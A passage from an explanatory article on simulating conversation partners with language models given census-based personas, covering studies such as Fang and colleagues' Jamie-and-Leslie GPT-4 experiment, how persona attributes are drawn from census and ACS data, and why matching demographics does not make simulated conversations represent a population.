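# Simulating conversation partners with language models given census demographics

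## Simulated conversation partners and the claim that they stand for a population

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large amount of human writing, that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Whoever sets up a chatbot can give it a system prompt, an instruction that applies throughout the conversation and that the other party normally does not see. Many system prompts set a task, such as answering questions about refunds. A system prompt can also describe a person, such as a 70-year-old retired nurse on a modest income, and tell the model to speak as her. This description is called a persona. A language model that plays a human participant in a conversation is called a simulated partner.

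Researchers can invent a persona or base it on one real individual. To study a whole population, they often draw the attributes (age, income, education, ethnicity) from official statistics, so that a few hundred of these census-based personas contain about the same share of pensioners or graduates as the country does. Although conversations with them look a lot like conversations with a cross-section of the public, interpreting the results that way requires several assumptions, and the census supports only one of them.

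### Why researchers replace people with models

Testing a chatbot requires people to talk to it, and recruiting them is slow and expensive. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) add that real people's attributes are correlated (income with education, age with health), so a researcher can rarely isolate the effect of one. They also note that a company may annoy its customers by testing an unfinished design on them.

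Personas avoid these difficulties because a researcher can write two that differ in only one respect, while people matched that closely would be very hard to recruit. Zhu and colleagues did this for an in-car assistant. They paired each of 50 personas with a twin who had the same background and travel priorities, and varied only whether the driver volunteered preferences or waited for the assistant to ask. When the task was to cancel a stop on the route, drivers who volunteered their preferences had them satisfied 18 to 44 percentage points more often, depending on which model played the driver.

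Li, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe MatrAIx as an infrastructure for testing digital products on simulated users. They expect a first screening to take hours, whereas a human study may take weeks, and they can rerun the same personas after every change to a product. Their collection holds 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, with up to 1,290 attributes each. Some records come from real material such as Wikipedia biographies, Amazon review histories and survey responses. A program generates the rest by drawing one attribute at a time, taking into account those it has already drawn. For each possible value of an attribute such as English proficiency, it multiplies three numbers: how common that value is in the population, an adjustment for the persona's first language and region, and either a zero if the combination is forbidden, such as a native English speaker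 with no English, or a one if it is allowed.

Li and colleagues released about a million of these records and selected them to approximate published figures for age, region, gender and urban or rural residence. Each of those figures is a marginal distribution, meaning the share of the population in each category of a single attribute. Matching four marginal distributions does not guarantee the right number of people with a given combination of attributes, such as elderly women in rural areas. That would require matching the joint distribution, which gives the share of the population with each combination. Li and colleagues do not claim to match the joint distribution across their 1,290 attributes.

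A researcher can turn a record into a conversation partner by giving it to a language model to play. In one MatrAIx study, each persona asked the same assistant for a meal plan that fitted its diet and tastes, then stated how likely it was to follow the plan. With GPT 5.5 playing the personas, 66% of the "empty nesters" gave the most common answer, compared with 46% of the "career changers". But Li and colleagues examined 82 attributes and, after correcting for multiple comparisons, found that none had a statistically significant association with the answer.

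Other projects use far fewer personas. In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) took 50 profiles from Nemotron-Personas-USA, a collection based on census and administrative statistics, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026). A language model played these people in conversation, hinting at a need without stating it, and Harfi and colleagues scored 16 chatbot models on whether they picked up the hints. The chatbot models saw the conversation but not the persona. The census-based profiles add variety among the simulated users. The scores measure the chatbot models rather than Americans, and Harfi and colleagues do not suggest otherwise.

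### Jamie and Leslie

An older and smaller experiment, *On LLM Wizards* (Fang, Bravo and colleagues, 2024), shows the whole procedure more plainly because it gave both speakers census-based personas. It used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as accessed in September 2023. That model is now several generations out of date, so its particular failings are of historical interest, but the experiment's design is still instructive.

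Simulating conversation partners with language models adapts the Wizard of Oz method, in which participants believe they are using a machine but a hidden person, the wizard, produces its responses. J. F. Kelley used the method in the early 1980s to develop programs that people could address in ordinary English. It lets designers watch how people treat a technology before anybody has built it, but every conversation needs a person to play the wizard. Robotics researchers later proposed the inverse, "Oz of Wizard", in which experimenters simulate the human to study the robot.

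Fang and colleagues used two copies of GPT-4 to simulate conversations between a member of the public and a future chatbot that persuades people to do socially useful things. One copy played the chatbot, which they call the Wizard, under the name Jamie. The other played the member of the public, which they call the Simulacrum, under the name Leslie. Each copy received a system prompt with its name and demographic attributes. Fang and colleagues report distributing these attributes, except for gender, according to the 2020 US census. The prompt also included instructions to converse from the character's point of view, stay in character, never swap roles with the other party, keep each message under 80 words and avoid repetition.

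They then varied the set-up at random between conversations. Jamie either admitted to being a chatbot or posed as human, and either party might state its demographics or be instructed to hide them. Jamie's task was to chat about anything, to chat about a given topic, or to chat about that topic and try to persuade Leslie. The topics were electric vehicles, greener household electricity (such as solar panels) and giving to charity. They also set Jamie's temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to a low, middle or high value.

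The simulation produced 131 conversations of 25 messages each, 13 from Jamie and 12 from Leslie. Fang and colleagues automatically checked them all for toxic language, negative sentiment, repetition, unreadable sentences and drift off the topic. They wanted to see how badly the Wizard could go wrong before people talked to it. The next stage is repair, in which an experimenter could retrain the model or rewrite its instructions. Fang and colleagues only chose the settings that had given the best conversations.

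For the second stage, Fang and colleagues recruited 56 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. All were adult US residents with a driving licence who neither owned nor leased an electric car. The researchers told them they would be talking to "Jamie", which now concealed its demographics and that it was an AI, and which tried to persuade them to switch to an electric car. After twelve turns, the participants filled in a questionnaire about the conversation. The researchers could then compare how Jamie behaved with Leslie and with people. Their expert readers noticed some of Jamie's faults, such as pushing on after a clear refusal, only in the conversations with people.

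They describe the first stage as a fast pilot that informs the second, and they write that testing with real people before a technology is deployed "should never be displaced with LLMs" (large language models).

### From the census to the public

Suppose a reader nevertheless wants to take Leslie's half of the 131 conversations as evidence of how Americans would respond to such a chatbot. Fang and colleagues do not put forward an argument for that, but one can reconstruct what it would have to be:

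1. The personas have the population's mix of attributes.
2. Stating those attributes in the system prompt makes the model speak as people with those attributes would.
3. Each simulated group has the opinions of the real group, and its members differ among themselves as much as real members do.
4. Each simulated group also converses as the real group does. Its members are as terse, as stubborn and as quick to lose interest.
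5. Each simulated person stays the same person throughout, from the first message to the last and whatever the experimenter varies.

Therefore the conversations represent the population.

The premises are easy to confuse, but one can hold when another fails. A model may give a simulated farmer the opinions most farmers hold but express them in the courteous, polished paragraphs of a chatbot, which makes the conversation unrealistic. It may also get both the opinions and the conversation right for three messages, then change its position in response to an argument that would not have persuaded a real farmer.

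The premise about the effect of stating attributes also requires personas to respond as real people with those attributes would, not just to follow their descriptions. Li and colleagues tested whether personas displayed the traits they were assigned, such as humour, politeness or a liking for jargon. A language model acting as judge found that they correctly displayed or avoided the traits in 366 of 400 trials. Zhu and colleagues deleted the persona descriptions in a simulated review of a patient's record for a clinical trial, and the association between the reviewer's profession and priorities fell from 0.93 to 0.06, on a scale where 1 is a perfect association. Both results show that a persona changes the model's responses, in the second case a great deal, but not that the responses match those of real people. An association of 0.93 might even be unrealistically high, since the priorities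 of human professionals seldom divide so neatly.

Matching the population's mix of attributes is the easiest part of the argument to get right, but it does little to ensure that the conclusion is correct. In a hypothetical town where 60% of adults are under 65, a researcher writes 100 personas in the same ratio and has each of them try the council's new chatbot. Half of the town's younger adults and a fifth of its older ones would use the chatbot again, which is 38% of all adults. But the model makes every persona agreeable and the older ones especially polite, so 70% of the younger personas and 90% of the older ones say they would use it again, which is 78% overall. The estimate is 40 points too high even though the personas match the town's age mix exactly.

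The arithmetic is general. If $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the population, $r_g$ the proportion of the real group that would respond in a certain way, and $s_g$ the proportion of the simulated group that does, then a simulation with the right mix misses the truth by

$$\sum_g w_g\,(s_g - r_g).$$

A census can supply the $w_g$. It has nothing to say about the differences in the brackets, and these cancel only by luck. (A wrong mix, conversely, does little harm where the groups hardly differ.)

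Li and colleagues showed one product page to identical cohorts of personas, played by three different language models, and recorded how many chose a paid plan. The share ranged from 23.2% with one model to 93.9% with another, and these results cannot both be close to what customers would do. Li and colleagues stress that a MatrAIx cohort is not a probability sample of any real population, but even a perfect sample would not have removed the difference, because the mix of attributes was already the same in every run.

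### Finding faults and estimating reactions

How much of the argument a researcher needs depends on what the conversations are for. Some researchers want to find faults in a chatbot, while others want to estimate how a population would react to it. People confuse these aims partly because the same transcripts can serve either one.

To find a fault, developers need only show that it can happen. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one simulated pensioner, the developer has something to fix, and it hardly matters whether pensioners make up 15% or 50% of the personas. Researchers may even distort the mix on purpose. Zhu and colleagues describe "stress-test" cohorts that over-represent people likely to struggle, such as patients who cannot afford care or have difficulty understanding health information, and they note that such cohorts do not estimate population proportions. The simulated user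 has to be plausible enough to provoke the fault. If the fault turns out to be an artefact, the developer has usually lost only an afternoon checking it.

There is good evidence that simulation can do this job. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers, which are chatbots that conduct research interviews, on three topics. Each interviewer covered each topic with 30 simulated participants and 30 real ones, for 450 real people in all. The study scored the interviews on 12 measures, such as how many leading questions the interviewer asked and how much of its guide it covered, and checked whether the interviewers that did well with simulated participants also did well with people. The average correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In both groups, the most common cause of a bad interview was that the interviewer kept repeating a question.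 One person complained of hearing it for the sixth time, and a simulated participant complained in nearly the same words.

Ivey and colleagues helped the simulation in this study by setting several of the simulated participants' traits, such as knowledge of the topic and willingness to disclose, to match what the human participants reported about themselves. The simulation was less accurate on how participants felt, with correlations of 0.67 for overall experience and 0.60 for comfort. The transcripts suggest that this was because simulated participants who disliked a question tended to say so, and the interviewer moved on. Real participants often kept quiet and complained in the questionnaire afterwards, so the interviewer kept probing. A developer who relied on the simulation alone would have overestimated how considerate the interviewer was.

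So even finding faults depends to some extent on simulated people conversing as real people do, and a test that finds no faults is much weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. Li and colleagues also warn that when the same model plays the user and powers the chatbot, the simulated user may accept answers that a person would have challenged, because it would have given the same answers itself. They have not measured this effect. Fang and colleagues used this arrangement in their first stage, where GPT-4 played both Jamie and Leslie.

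Using simulation to decide what to test on people next falls between the two aims. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this "simulate-then-validate" and regard it as exploratory work, as opposed to confirmatory work, which is meant to establish a fact about people. Zhu and colleagues' study of a professional networking site is an example. About 98% of personas found the sign-up page, and about 1% said they would register, citing worries about identity checks and what would happen to their documents. Nobody has shown that the 1% predicts real registrations, but the result is a good reason to ask real users about identity checks. One risk of using simulation this way is that models produce significant effects too readily. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 published experiments, in which models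 reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also returned significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Estimating a population's reaction is more demanding because the answer is a number that depends on every premise. *Wrong Together* (2026) argues that realistic individual responses from simulated participants are not enough, and that the quantities researchers calculate from them must also be accurate. Hullman and colleagues show that these quantities can be wrong even when a model is nearly right about everybody. Suppose a researcher asks whether supporters of one party give more to charity than supporters of another, equally large party. The model overstates every gift by two dollars for one party and understates it by two dollars for the other. These errors cancel in the estimate of the average gift, but the estimated difference between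 the parties is off by four dollars, which could double a real difference or erase it. Small errors do damage when they correlate with group membership, which is what a census-based persona specifies.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), who work at Spotify, reach a similar view in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. An A/B test shows two versions of something to randomly chosen users and compares the results, and they ask when language models could stand in for the users. One of their conditions is that the simulated users have the same attributes as the real population. They call it "trivially satisfied" if one samples the profiles from that population, and spend most of the paper on the other conditions. The model's response has to carry all the information about how the change affects people, and the relation between model and human responses has to be the same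 in the new test as in the human data from which the researcher learned it. On data from real headline tests by the website Upworthy, the model's raw responses recovered 39% of the headlines' effect on people. A correction learned from human responses recovered the rest, but for something really new there are no human responses to learn from. They therefore conclude that a test on models is correct "only by assumption", whereas a test on people is correct by design.

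By this standard, Fang and colleagues' experiment is mostly a search for faults. They varied Leslie's demographics partly to find out whether Jamie would turn nasty towards members of minorities. Census proportions are, if anything, a handicap for that purpose, because combinations of attributes that are rare in the population are also rare among the 131 conversations, and a tester would want many of them. But Fang and colleagues also suggest in their discussion that data from users, including simulated ones, can help developers anticipate the public's attitudes to a technology that does not yet exist. Anticipating those attitudes means making an estimate about people, which requires all five premises for the data that comes from Leslie.

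## What the census measures and how attributes are drawn from it

To represent the American public, the 131 Leslies need the public's mix of ages, incomes and so on. Fang and colleagues write that the distribution of the Leslies' attributes, except for gender, "followed 2020 US Census data". A footnote cites the results of the US Census Bureau's ten-yearly count of all residents. Three of the five attributes besides gender cannot have come from that source, because the Bureau did not ask about them in that count.

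The questionnaire had only seven questions, according to Social Explorer's *2020 Census FAQ*. One person per household stated how many people lived there and whether they owned or rented the home. According to the Population Reference Bureau's *Why Are They Asking That?*, that person also gave each member's name, sex, age, date of birth, race, Hispanic origin and relationship to the person answering. The Census Bureau did not ask about citizenship, as the City of Kenosha, Wisconsin, assured its residents. Some of the recorded answers are educated guesses. When a household left out someone's Hispanic origin, the Bureau first looked in earlier census records and other government files, then copied the answer of a relative in the household, and as a last resort used the answer of another household of the same race, according to its *Additional Instructions for Respondents*.

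Most other questions that people associate with a census are in the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Bureau sends to a sample of about 3.5 million addresses a year. Its topics include income, education, occupation, marital status, place of birth, citizenship, disability, health insurance, military service, language spoken at home and number of vehicles.

| Attribute given to Jamie and Leslie | 2020 census | ACS |
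|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Yes |
| Ethnicity | Yes, as two questions (race and Hispanic origin) | Yes, as two questions |
| Income | No | Yes |
| Education | No | Yes |
| Political party | No | No |
| Gender | Sex only | Sex only |

People often call ACS figures "census data", and Fang and colleagues may have done the same. If so, their income and education shares come from a good source under the wrong name. Party is a more serious problem because the Bureau does not ask about it in either questionnaire, and Fang and colleagues name no other source. Readers therefore cannot tell from the article what party shares the study used or whether those shares were right.

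The options in the paper's appendix raise further doubts. The age bands are 18 to 24, 24 to 55, 45 to 54, 55 to 64, 65 to 74, and 85 or older. The second band contains the third, and there is no band for people aged 75 to 84, who make up roughly 6% of American adults. At least part of this is probably a misprint, because a sample conversation in the paper features a Jamie aged "25–44". The party options are Democratic, Republican, Libertarian, Socialist and Green, with none for independents, although about four in ten Americans call themselves independent in polls. If the list is accurate, every Leslie who discussed electric cars was assigned a party, even though the parties disagree about electric cars.

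Two other attributes are ambiguous. Ethnicity is a single list (White, Latino or Hispanic, Black or African American, Asian American, Other), but in the Bureau's figures Hispanic people can be of any race, so converting those figures requires a rule for people who are both Black and Hispanic. "Income" could mean personal or household income. The ACS records both, and a student living with two well-paid parents would rank near the bottom by personal income and near the top by household income.

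Fang and colleagues also left out some attributes relevant to their topic. The ACS covers whether a household rents, what kind of building it lives in and how many vehicles it has. Jamie sometimes wrongly assumed that people could charge a car at home overnight, and Leslies with those attributes might have raised the problem of charging before any real participant did.

### Separate draws and joint draws

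A researcher with good figures for each attribute still has to decide whether to draw the attributes separately or together. Take an invented population of 1,000, in which 200 people are over 65, 60 are students and 2 are both. A program that draws the attributes separately gives each persona a 20% chance of being over 65 and, whatever the result, a 6% chance of being a student. Among 1,000 personas it will produce on average

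$$1{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.06 = 12$$

elderly students, six times as many as there should be. Both marginal distributions are correct, so a researcher who checked the ages and then the number of students would find nothing wrong.

How much this error matters depends on the research question. The personas include ten too many elderly students, ten too few younger students, ten too few elderly non-students and ten too many younger non-students. Half the sum of these differences is 20 people, or 2% of the population, which statisticians call the total variation distance. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 100% when they do not overlap at all. If each simulated group responded exactly as the real group does, the wrong mix could shift the share of all personas giving a certain response by at most this distance, or 2 percentage points. That is small enough for a researcher who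 wants one figure for the whole population, but not for one studying students, because a fifth of the student personas are over 65 when the true share is one in thirty.

Each additional attribute drawn separately adds errors of this kind, and some of the resulting people could not exist. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* gives the example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years and lives alone.

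Fang and colleagues do not say whether they drew attributes jointly or separately. They write that some combinations of attributes are more common and others "highly unlikely to appear", but that is also true of separate draws, since two rare attributes will seldom coincide by chance.

Often no joint figures exist for the population. The researcher has official totals for each attribute, plus a survey that shows how the attributes occur together but overrepresents one group. Iterative proportional fitting, which pollsters call raking, combines the two. Suppose a survey of 100 people contains 40 younger renters, 10 younger homeowners, 20 older renters and 30 older homeowners. Based on the official totals, it should contain 60 younger and 40 older people, and 50 renters and 50 homeowners.

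| | Survey | After correcting age | After correcting tenure | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, rents | 40 | 48 | 37.5 | 40 |
| Younger, owns | 10 | 12 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Older, rents | 20 | 16 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Older, owns | 30 | 24 | 33.3 | 30 |

The survey has 50 people in each age group, so the procedure multiplies both younger groups by 60/50 and both older groups by 40/50. The age totals are now right, but there are 64 renters and 36 owners, so it multiplies the renters by 50/64 and the owners by 50/36. That corrects tenure but moves the age totals slightly off, to 54.2 and 45.8. The procedure repeats both steps until all the totals are right at once.

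One quantity never changes along the way. In the survey, the odds that a younger person rents are 40 to 10, and the odds for an older person are 20 to 30. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 6. After the first round it is

$$\frac{37.5 \times 33.3}{16.7 \times 12.5} = 6,$$

and it is still 6 at the end. Each step multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by the same number, so it cannot change. The official totals therefore fix the size of each group, while the association between age and renting comes entirely from the survey. If the survey has the association wrong, the personas will too. A researcher who has no survey and starts with 25 people in every cell ends up with 30, 30, 20 and 20, exactly what separate draws would give on average. A combination that is missing from the survey also stays missing, because multiplying zero gives zero.

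### Copying whole survey respondents

The most reliable way to get realistic combinations of attributes is to copy them from real people. The Census Bureau releases anonymised records of individual ACS respondents, known as microdata, and a persona can take all its attributes from a single record. There is then no need to estimate how education relates to income or age to marriage, because the respondent's answers already reflect those relationships.

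Each record has a person weight, the number of people in the population it represents, and should be drawn in proportion to that weight. If a rural widow's record has a weight of 50 and a young city renter's has a weight of 150, the renter should be three times as likely to become a persona. Drawing without the weights produces personas that match the people in the file, who differ from the population because the Bureau samples some areas more heavily and some people are less likely to respond.

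Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, used ACS microdata because ordinary census tables give little information about combinations of attributes. They made 1,586 personas for testing whether chatbots can adapt to people with different values, and they report that the personas' distributions closely track the census figures. They do not mention person weights. Researchers should treat the paper's filtering step with care, because GPT-4 read the draft profiles and rejected about 8.5% of them as inconsistent. Any combination of attributes that a real respondent reported is possible, so either the processing had introduced contradictions or GPT-4 was removing unusual people. The filter also let through a ten-year-old girl, one of the two complete personas in the appendix, whose employment status is "Unemployed", a term that official statistics never apply to children.

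Castricato and colleagues then added attributes that the ACS does not cover, such as personality, religion, politics and mannerisms. The other complete persona is a 73-year-old woman, born in the Philippines and now a US citizen, who is a Democrat, loves gardening and talks with her hands. The Bureau asks people about their age, birthplace and citizenship, so a researcher can check those attributes against its figures. It has no figures on how many retired Filipino Americans are Democrats or talk with their hands. A persona set that "matches the census" therefore matches it only on the attributes that the Bureau measures, and the attributes added later may influence the conversation more.

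Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, did use the weights. They needed simulated users for a study of what a chatbot with a memory can infer about people, and they took all 24 attributes of each user from one respondent to the 2024 ACS and that respondent's household. They first drew 100,000 records, each with a probability proportional to its person weight. The weighted sample represents only the people they considered eligible, who were adults living in households with an occupation on record. This excludes people in prisons, nursing homes and student dormitories. It also excludes most people who retired long ago, because the ACS records an occupation only for those who have worked in the past five years.

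### Building people from statistical tables

Microdata are also limited, because the Bureau protects respondents by giving their location only as a fairly large area and merging some occupations. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas collections, which supplied the simulated users in *ProactBench*, are drawn from a probabilistic graphical model rather than copied from respondents. The model specifies which attributes depend on which others and the probabilities for each dependency, which NVIDIA estimates from census tables, administrative records and public surveys. A simple version might draw a persona's age, sex and postal area, then an education level from the probabilities for people of that age and sex in that area, then an occupation from the probabilities for people with that education. As in MatrAIx, each draw takes account of earlier ones, so the model rarely produces implausible combinations,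 such as a child who is a surgeon.

The map also has to leave out some dependencies. In *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025), NVIDIA states one of its assumptions, that occupation does not depend on postal area once education, age and sex are known:

$$P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{education, age, sex, area}) = P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{education, age, sex}).$$

Under this assumption, a 40-year-old man with a high-school diploma is as likely to be a commercial fisherman in Nebraska as on the coast of Alaska. Occupations still vary from place to place, but only because education, age and sex do. The model makes this assumption because more than 560 occupations and about 29,000 postal areas give some 16 million pairs, even before considering age, and no survey is large enough to cover them all. Leaving out the direct link between occupation and place probably matters little for a test of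 a banking chatbot, but a study of how people in mining towns feel about electric cars would need it.

NVIDIA draws each persona's scores for five personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, from the same bell curve, separately from the other attributes. A persona's age therefore has no effect on its conscientiousness, although psychologists find that conscientiousness tends to rise through adulthood. A language model then writes descriptions of the person from all these attributes. NVIDIA announced 6 million American personas in *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025), but these are six descriptions for each of a million sets of attributes, so there are at most a million simulated people.

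In *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, Song and Hong (2026) measured how well the Korean collection matches the population. They divided its million records into 204 cells by sex, age group and province, and compared the share in each cell with official statistics. The total variation distance from South Korea's resident register for April 2026 was 1.81 percentage points, which is about the margin of error of a survey with 2,900 respondents and smaller than that of most opinion polls.

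The same personas were only 0.56 points from the 2024 census count of Korean nationals. The register counts people at their registered address, even if they live abroad, while the census counts them where they usually live, and the two sets of figures are from different dates. The personas are also fixed, so their distance from the population changes over time. Song and Hong found that the distance from the register was smallest for January 2025, and that by April 2026 the register itself had shifted by more than twice that distance. "Matches the census" therefore has no definite meaning without a specified count and date.

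These results are excellent, but they concern three attributes for which NVIDIA reports no independence assumption. Song and Hong also describe an earlier audit in which Bae examined combinations of attributes that NVIDIA does treat as independent in the Korean data. The personas matched official figures on each attribute separately but not on the combinations. So the personas are probably most accurate on the basic attributes that researchers usually check.

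Some researchers skip official statistics and ask a language model to invent a varied set of people. An audit of 10,138 personas invented by ten language models found that their ages, education and incomes differed substantially from US census benchmarks. Most of the models also reused a small set of popular names, although some came closer to the real population's range when they generated the personas incrementally. NVIDIA reports that ages chosen by a language model typically form a bell curve, with too many people in the middle. Even drawing each attribute separately from official tables works clearly better, because it gets each attribute right on its own.

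### Departing from the population on purpose

A good match is sometimes the wrong goal. Kaneko and colleagues had a representative pool of 100,000 records, but they wanted only 300 users, and 300 typical Americans would include very few people with rare attributes. They therefore picked the 300 one at a time. At each step they took 300 candidates at random from the pool and added the one that brought the selection closest to having equal numbers in every category. In their measure of closeness, a selection $S$ has the score

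$$D(S)=\sum_a \frac{1}{k_a}\sum_v \left(n_{a,v}-\frac{|S|}{k_a}\right)^2,$$

where $k_a$ is the number of categories of attribute $a$ and $n_{a,v}$ is the number of selected people in category $v$. Lower scores are better. Military service has two categories, so the ideal is 150 people who have served and 150 who have not, although only about 6% of American adults are veterans. With 24 attributes to balance at once, the selection cannot reach the ideal on all of them, but it moves in that direction.

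The 300 users therefore have combinations of attributes found in real people, but the proportions do not match those in the population. That suits a study that compares the same users under different conditions, and Kaneko and colleagues do not claim that the final 300 are representative. But a reader who sees only that the attributes are "drawn from U.S. Census microdata" could easily assume that the users are representative.

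*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots respond safely to people who may be suicidal. A proportional sample of 100 adults would contain hardly anyone at high risk, so clinicians set the shares at 30% high risk, 30% medium risk, 30% low risk and, for comparison, 10% no risk. Within each group, other characteristics, such as age, gender, financial stress and social isolation, were assigned at random and independently of one another. Clinicians then checked the finished list. Belli and colleagues gave the personas no race and kept their names out of the system prompt because they feared that the model would act out stereotypes.

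Independent draws caused the surplus of elderly students, but they help separate the effects of poverty, isolation and suicide risk. These tend to occur together in the real population, so if a chatbot served poor users badly, it would be hard to tell which of the three was responsible. The separation is only approximate, because with 100 personas some associations will remain by chance. Because the draws are independent, the personas cannot be used to estimate how often these troubles coincide in the real population.

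Like Zhu and colleagues' stress-test cohorts, these personas do not give a failure rate for the public. Suppose a chatbot responds badly to 20% of high-risk personas, 10% of medium-risk ones, 5% of low-risk ones and none of the rest. In the VERA-MH mix it fails 10.5% of the time. If the people who actually use it are 1% high-risk, 2% medium-risk, 7% low-risk and 90% without risk, it fails 0.75% of the time. Over-representing rare groups does little harm if the report gives each group's results separately and the true shares are known, because a researcher can then weight each result by its group's true share to calculate the rate for actual users.

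### How few people 131 is

Fang and colleagues followed population shares instead, as best they could, with 131 conversations. Even a perfect procedure cannot put much of a country into 131 draws. The chance that a single draw misses a group that makes up 1% of the population is 0.99, so the chance that all of them miss it is

$$0.99^{131} \approx 0.27.$$

The group would be missing from more than a quarter of samples. It takes 299 draws to be 95% sure of including at least one member, and a single member is not enough to show how much people in the group differ.

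Larger groups do appear, but with too few members to support conclusions about them. A group that makes up 13% of the population would have about 17 Leslies. If half of them agreed to buy an electric car, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points, compared with 8 or 9 points for all 131 Leslies. These margins account only for random sampling and assume that the model portrays each person perfectly.

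Fang and colleagues also divided the conversations among 27 combinations of settings, with just under five conversations for each, so most demographic groups cannot have appeared under most settings. They report that the tone of Jamie's messages did not differ significantly with Leslie's demographics. This rules out gross hostility towards large groups but is weak evidence about small ones.

A researcher with a million Nemotron records can easily run more than 131 conversations. Repeating conversations with one persona shows how much the model's responses vary when the person stays the same, but it doesn't add people to the sample, so it can't replace using more personas.

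### People and traits that official categories miss

Sampling from census figures cannot produce people whom the census categories leave out. The Bureau records sex as male or female and, as NVIDIA notes, has no comprehensive statistics on gender apart from sex. Fang and colleagues wanted to include non-binary people, so they took gender proportions from a dataset released with a study of how people perceive and use plug-in hybrid cars. Its options were woman, man, transgender and non-conforming. This adds some people whom the census figures would have left out, but their share of the participants in a car study is not a reliable estimate of their share of the population. The options also force a transgender woman to choose between two categories that both apply to her.

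Neither the census nor the ACS covers religion or political party. The ACS question on marital status has no category for couples who live together unmarried, as Kaneko and colleagues point out. The Census Bureau makes special arrangements to count people who are homeless or live in prisons, barracks and nursing homes, according to the Population Reference Bureau, but a researcher who keeps only household residents removes most of them. That exclusion matters little for a shopping assistant but would matter a great deal for a chatbot that helps people apply for housing.

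Researchers often ignore attributes that official statistics provide. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies published at major conferences between 2023 and 2025. Gender appeared in 25 of them, age in 19 and race or ethnicity in 17. Disability appeared in only 5 and veteran status in 1, although the ACS covers both. About half of the studies mentioned no demographic attributes in their main text. The most common target was an unspecified "general population" (43% of studies), and only 35% of studies discussed whether their personas were representative.

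Some of the others had little reason to, since 11% of the studies simulated fictional characters or similar figures. The review also covers only papers with the word "persona" in the title or abstract. Even so, readers of this literature usually cannot tell whom the personas represent.

Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist with six headings:

- **Application:** what task the study measures, and in what setting.
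- **Population:** whom the personas represent, and by which attributes.
- **Data source:** where the attributes come from, and how the researchers constructed the personas.
- **Ecological validity:** whether the personas reflect the relevant population, and whether the conversations resemble real use.
- **Reproducibility:** whether the code and the complete set of personas are available.
- **Generalisability:** what the researchers compared their results with, and what limitations, funding and ethical issues they disclose.

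Song and Hong ask the makers of persona collections to name the official statistics they used, with the date and population definition, and to explain how they allocated people to combinations of attributes. Fang and colleagues print their prompts and every option for every attribute, which is more than many researchers do. They do not report the share of each option, the source for the party attribute or how they drew the attributes. A table with 131 rows, one for each Leslie, would show which attributes and combinations the simulation contained.

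## How a list of attributes changes what a model says

Even if every Leslie had the right attributes, GPT-4 would have received them only as words in a system prompt. Putting words in a prompt differs from selecting people from a population, although researchers call both "conditioning".

### Two meanings of conditioning

A statistician who conditions on a set of attributes $d$, such as "woman, over 65, no degree", restricts the population to the people who have them and looks at what those people do. $P(u \mid d, h)$ is the share of them who would give response $u$ (a refusal, say) after the dialogue $h$. To get the response of the whole population, the statistician averages over the groups and weights each by its share $p(d)$:

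$$P(u \mid h)=\sum_d p(d)\,P(u \mid d,h).$$

This quantity is the target of a census-based simulation. (The weights are exactly $p(d)$ only while the dialogue is the same for everyone, as with a fixed opening message. Later, $h$ includes the person's own replies, which carry information about who is speaking.) *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) stresses that survey targets of this kind describe how groups answered in the past, and are neither fixed properties of an identity nor predictions about individuals.

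A researcher who conditions a language model instead writes a text about the attributes, $t(d)$, and puts it in the prompt. The model then outputs probabilities $Q(u \mid t(d), h)$. The simulation uses $Q$ where the formula has $P$, but nothing about how language models work guarantees that the two are equal.

One reason is that the model learns from people's writing, and people seldom mention their age unless it is relevant to what they are saying. Suppose people over 70 post 1,000 messages about cars. Only 20 mention the writer's age, and 15 of those complain about touchscreens. Of the other 980, 196 make the same complaint. Complaints then make up 21% of all the messages but 75% of those that mention age. A model that had learned perfectly what people write when they mention their age would make three-quarters of its older drivers complain. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues also point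 out in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* that some of the cues researchers use to convey a group to a model are rare in real interactions. Other people, including novelists and advertisers, also wrote much of the text about older women that the model learned from.

If prompting a model with a list of attributes were the same as restricting the population to people who have them, two prompts that stated the same attributes would produce the same distribution of responses, because they pick out the same people. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares such prompts for countries. One prompt states that the user is from a certain country, another asks the model to answer as a person from there, and another asks it to forecast how a respondent from there would answer. Each prompt has the same human target, the weighted answers of survey respondents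 from that country.

### Five ways to describe one person

The text about a persona can take many forms. These examples all describe the same invented woman.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| List of attributes | Sex: female. Age: 70. Ethnicity: Hispanic. Income: $31,000. |
| Interview | An interviewer asks her sex, age and ethnicity, she answers each question, and the model carries on in her voice. |
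| Name | Ms Garcia |
| Model-written biography | Elena Garcia is a retired nurse who loves her garden and is proud of her big family. |
| Matched life story | We moved a lot when I was small, and at sixteen I left school to look after my brothers... |

A list of attributes is the format closest to a census record. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a list without a backstory or role-play instructions, to avoid pushing the model towards culturally suggestive answers, but even a bare list may not be neutral.

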